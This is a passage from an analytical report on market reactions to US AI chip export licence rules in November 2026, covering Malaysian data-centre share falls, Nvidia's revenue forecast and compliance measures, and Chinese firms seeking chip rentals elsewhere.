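The share price of GDS, a Chinese data center company listed in New York and Hong Kong, is a poor measure of the controls' effect in Southeast Asia. GDS separated its Southeast Asian business, now called DayOne, at the end of 2024 and kept a minority stake. Most of its value therefore depended on data centers inside China, which the rules on Malaysia do not directly affect.

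### Malaysian and Singaporean shares on 17 November 2026

The Malaysian shares fell much more than Nvidia's or AMD's did on any of the 2025 dates. The table compares companies with different ties to data centers. *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026) is the source for the two YTL companies' figures, which are from around midday. The other figures are based on Awani's closing prices.

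| Company | Business | Change | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN Holdings | Cables and substations | −19.6% | −18.8 points |
| Nationgate | Electronics, including AI servers | −13.7% | −12.9 points |
| YTL Power | Power, water and AI data centers | Nearly −10% | About −9 points |
| YTL Corp | YTL Power's parent | −8% | About −7 points |
| CIMB | Banking | −1.7% | −0.9 points |
| Tenaga Nasional | National electricity supply | −1.3% | −0.4 points |
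| Maybank | Banking | −0.1% | +0.7 points |

Latiff and Kok report that shares in two large builders, Gamuda and Sunway Construction, also fell. Five data center stocks triggered a suspension of intraday short selling, according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The suspension stops them from adding to a steep fall.

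Shares in the companies most dependent on new data centers generally fell furthest, which suggests that investors were reacting to more than the general market. YTL Power also owns power stations and a water company. If data centers made up a third of its value, a 10% fall in the company's value would mean that investors had cut the value of the data centers by about 30%. The banks' shares hardly moved, but this does not contradict the reports of lenders pausing deals, because data center loans are a small part of their business.

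But shares in some Malaysian technology companies that do not run data centers also fell sharply. ViTrox, which makes inspection machines for electronics factories, lost 6.3%, and the chip packaging company Malaysian Pacific Industries lost 5.1%. Neither needs to import advanced AI chips for its main business. If a broad sell-off in technology shares accounts for five or six percentage points of each decline, about eight points of Nationgate's fall and four of YTL Power's would remain unexplained.

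That adjustment may be too large, because Awani lists ViTrox and Malaysian Pacific Industries among the day's biggest losers. In Singapore, the chip testing company AEM fell only 2.9%, and Frencken, a supplier to the equipment maker ASML, fell 3.9%. Among suppliers outside the five countries, Japan's Furukawa Electric and Taiwan's Delta Electronics each fell more than 5%, which Latiff and Kok describe as a knock-on effect of the rule. Investors may have expected fewer orders for cables and cooling systems in Southeast Asia, or they may have been selling anything connected with AI.

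### Why November 2026 is hard to read

AI shares had plunged around the world on 5 November, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November amid the Megaspeed scandal. Malaysian shares were still falling on 16 November, before BIS's announcement could affect them. The Star's *FBM KLCI continues decline as AI mood sours* (2026) attributes the fall to a worsening mood about AI worldwide.

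American shares then fell overnight. Thong Pak Leng, vice-president of equity research at the Malaysian broker Rakuten Trade, told the news agency Bernama that uncertainty about Nvidia had driven the fall and that the chip restrictions had contributed. Subtracting the Malaysian market's return from YTL Power's removes only the effect this news had on all companies equally. Because YTL Power is an Nvidia partner, the news about Nvidia could have lowered its share price more than a bank's, on the same day that the rule would have lowered it.

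Share price moves over a longer period are even harder to attribute to the new licence requirements. The Star's *Bursa Malaysia slides as concerns remain over US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the Malaysian market did not recover on 18 November. Two days later, YTL Power denied reports that its Johor data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026) quotes the company calling them "completely untrue". Those reports could have moved YTL Power's shares for reasons unrelated to the licence requirements, whether or not they were accurate.

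Another global sell-off reached Malaysia on 23 November, according to The Star's *FBM KLCI extends fall as AI panic selling spreads across Asian markets* (2026). The Star's *FBM KLCI slides back on profit-taking* (2026) reports that the market rebounded strongly on the 24th and slipped again on the 25th. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang on the 23rd in the United States, so the rebound may have had as much to do with Nvidia as with licences. The rebound was also market-wide, so it does not show that MN Holdings or YTL Power recovered their losses.

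The rule's effect on Nvidia is almost impossible to isolate. Nvidia's shares opened more than 10% lower after Huang's resignation but closed down only 4.34%, according to *Nvidia's 4.34% Slide Exposes the Remote-Access Export Choke Point* (2026), an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the shares later fell about 13% after the company's results. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so its figure needs to be checked against exchange prices. Even if it is right, investors were also responding to the results, the change of leadership and an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

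### Nvidia's forecast and the possible loss of sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year. The company had increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion.

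The quarterly forecast is less strong than it looks, because the new quarter has an extra week:

115.8 ÷ 13 ≈ $8.9 billion a week

130 ÷ 14 ≈ $9.3 billion a week

Weekly revenue would therefore grow by about 4%, compared with 20% in the previous quarter. Lost sales in Southeast Asia could be one reason for the slowdown, but so could limited supply or ordinary caution.

Nvidia's forecast included no revenue from data center computing in China. This assumption applies to chips sold to China and doesn't show how much Nvidia expected to sell to Malaysian companies with Chinese tenants. The forecast has a margin of 3%, or $3.9 billion, in either direction, so revenue could stay within the forecast range even if shipments to the region were substantially interrupted.

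Nvidia's sales by country do not reliably show its exposure to data centers in those countries. In February 2025, Singapore's government said that 22% of Nvidia's sales were booked to entities with operations in Singapore, but that only 1% of its sales physically arrived there, Latiff and Kok report. At those shares, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue would include $25.5 billion booked to such entities and $1.2 billion in goods that arrived in Singapore. Treating all the booked sales as chips for Singaporean data centers would exaggerate Nvidia's exposure about twentyfold.

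A rough ceiling is possible using the Institute for Progress's forecast of Chinese rentals abroad. On earlier trends, these would have grown in 2027 by computing power equal to 1.8 million H100s, or about 710,000 B200s. ByteDance's planned systems in Malaysia cost about $69,000 per B200, including the servers. At that price, the additional chips would cost

710,000 × $69,000 ≈ $49 billion

This potential loss is a little over 9% of Nvidia's forecast quarterly revenue multiplied by four. Nvidia would lose that much only if BIS refused every licence, the operators found no other customers and nobody else bought the chips. Server makers would also bear part of the loss. Nvidia's actual loss is probably much lower, but a Malaysian operator that had expected to house those chips could lose most of its planned business.

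### Changes by Nvidia and its suppliers

On 17 November, Nvidia's board announced a standing committee on national security and export controls. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that the company's trade compliance staff will answer directly to the committee. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told them that stricter compliance could make Nvidia politically safer but gradually erode its competitive edge.

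In *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, Morales (2026) wrote on 26 November that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had reportedly been instructed to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. This is the rule's most immediate practical effect, but it need not be permanent, because shipments can resume once suppliers have the necessary licences.

Nvidia's new compliance programme, announced on 30 November, is likely to last longer. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional software for confirming the identity and location of chips. The company also said it was applying the remote access rules worldwide and supported writing them into law. Its support could help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate.

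Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data center chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. Extending it would help BIS find missing chips, but not identify who is renting a chip. The new requirement also does not cover American cloud companies, although the remote access control does.

Uncertainty about Nvidia continued despite these measures. On 4 December, the company missed the deadline for its detailed quarterly report because of problems with its internal financial controls, according to *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026). Nvidia said Huang's testimony to Congress had also contributed to its decision to ask for more time. Investors who had hoped the report would give more detail about the rule's costs would have to wait.

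### Chinese customers and new projects

Some Chinese companies had started looking beyond Southeast Asia before BIS announced the rule. Moonshot held talks with European cloud companies about renting more than 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, mainly to run models and possibly to train them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026), which cites CNBC.

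Moving to Europe would avoid the five-country licence requirement but not the remote access control, which applies to data centers anywhere. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 320 million, almost 27 times the threshold. A single data center can supply 300 B200s without a licence, so Moonshot would need at least 27 unlinked data centers to rent all 8,000 without one. It could run many separate copies of a model on them, but it could not efficiently train one large model across them.

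The more lasting effect on data center owners may be on projects they have not yet started. The credit rating agency Fitch expects data center investment in Asia and the Pacific to slow and become more selective, with most pressure on operators that need Chinese customers and American chips, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026). Analysts at Malaysia's MBSB Bank similarly told clients that facilities with Chinese AI customers or opaque rental arrangements might face longer licensing and customer checks.

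Hancock reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals" in the Gulf after Huang's departure, partly because of Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders. Nvidia has since reinstated Huang. Winter-Levy also expected tighter compliance, which is now company policy regardless of who runs Nvidia.
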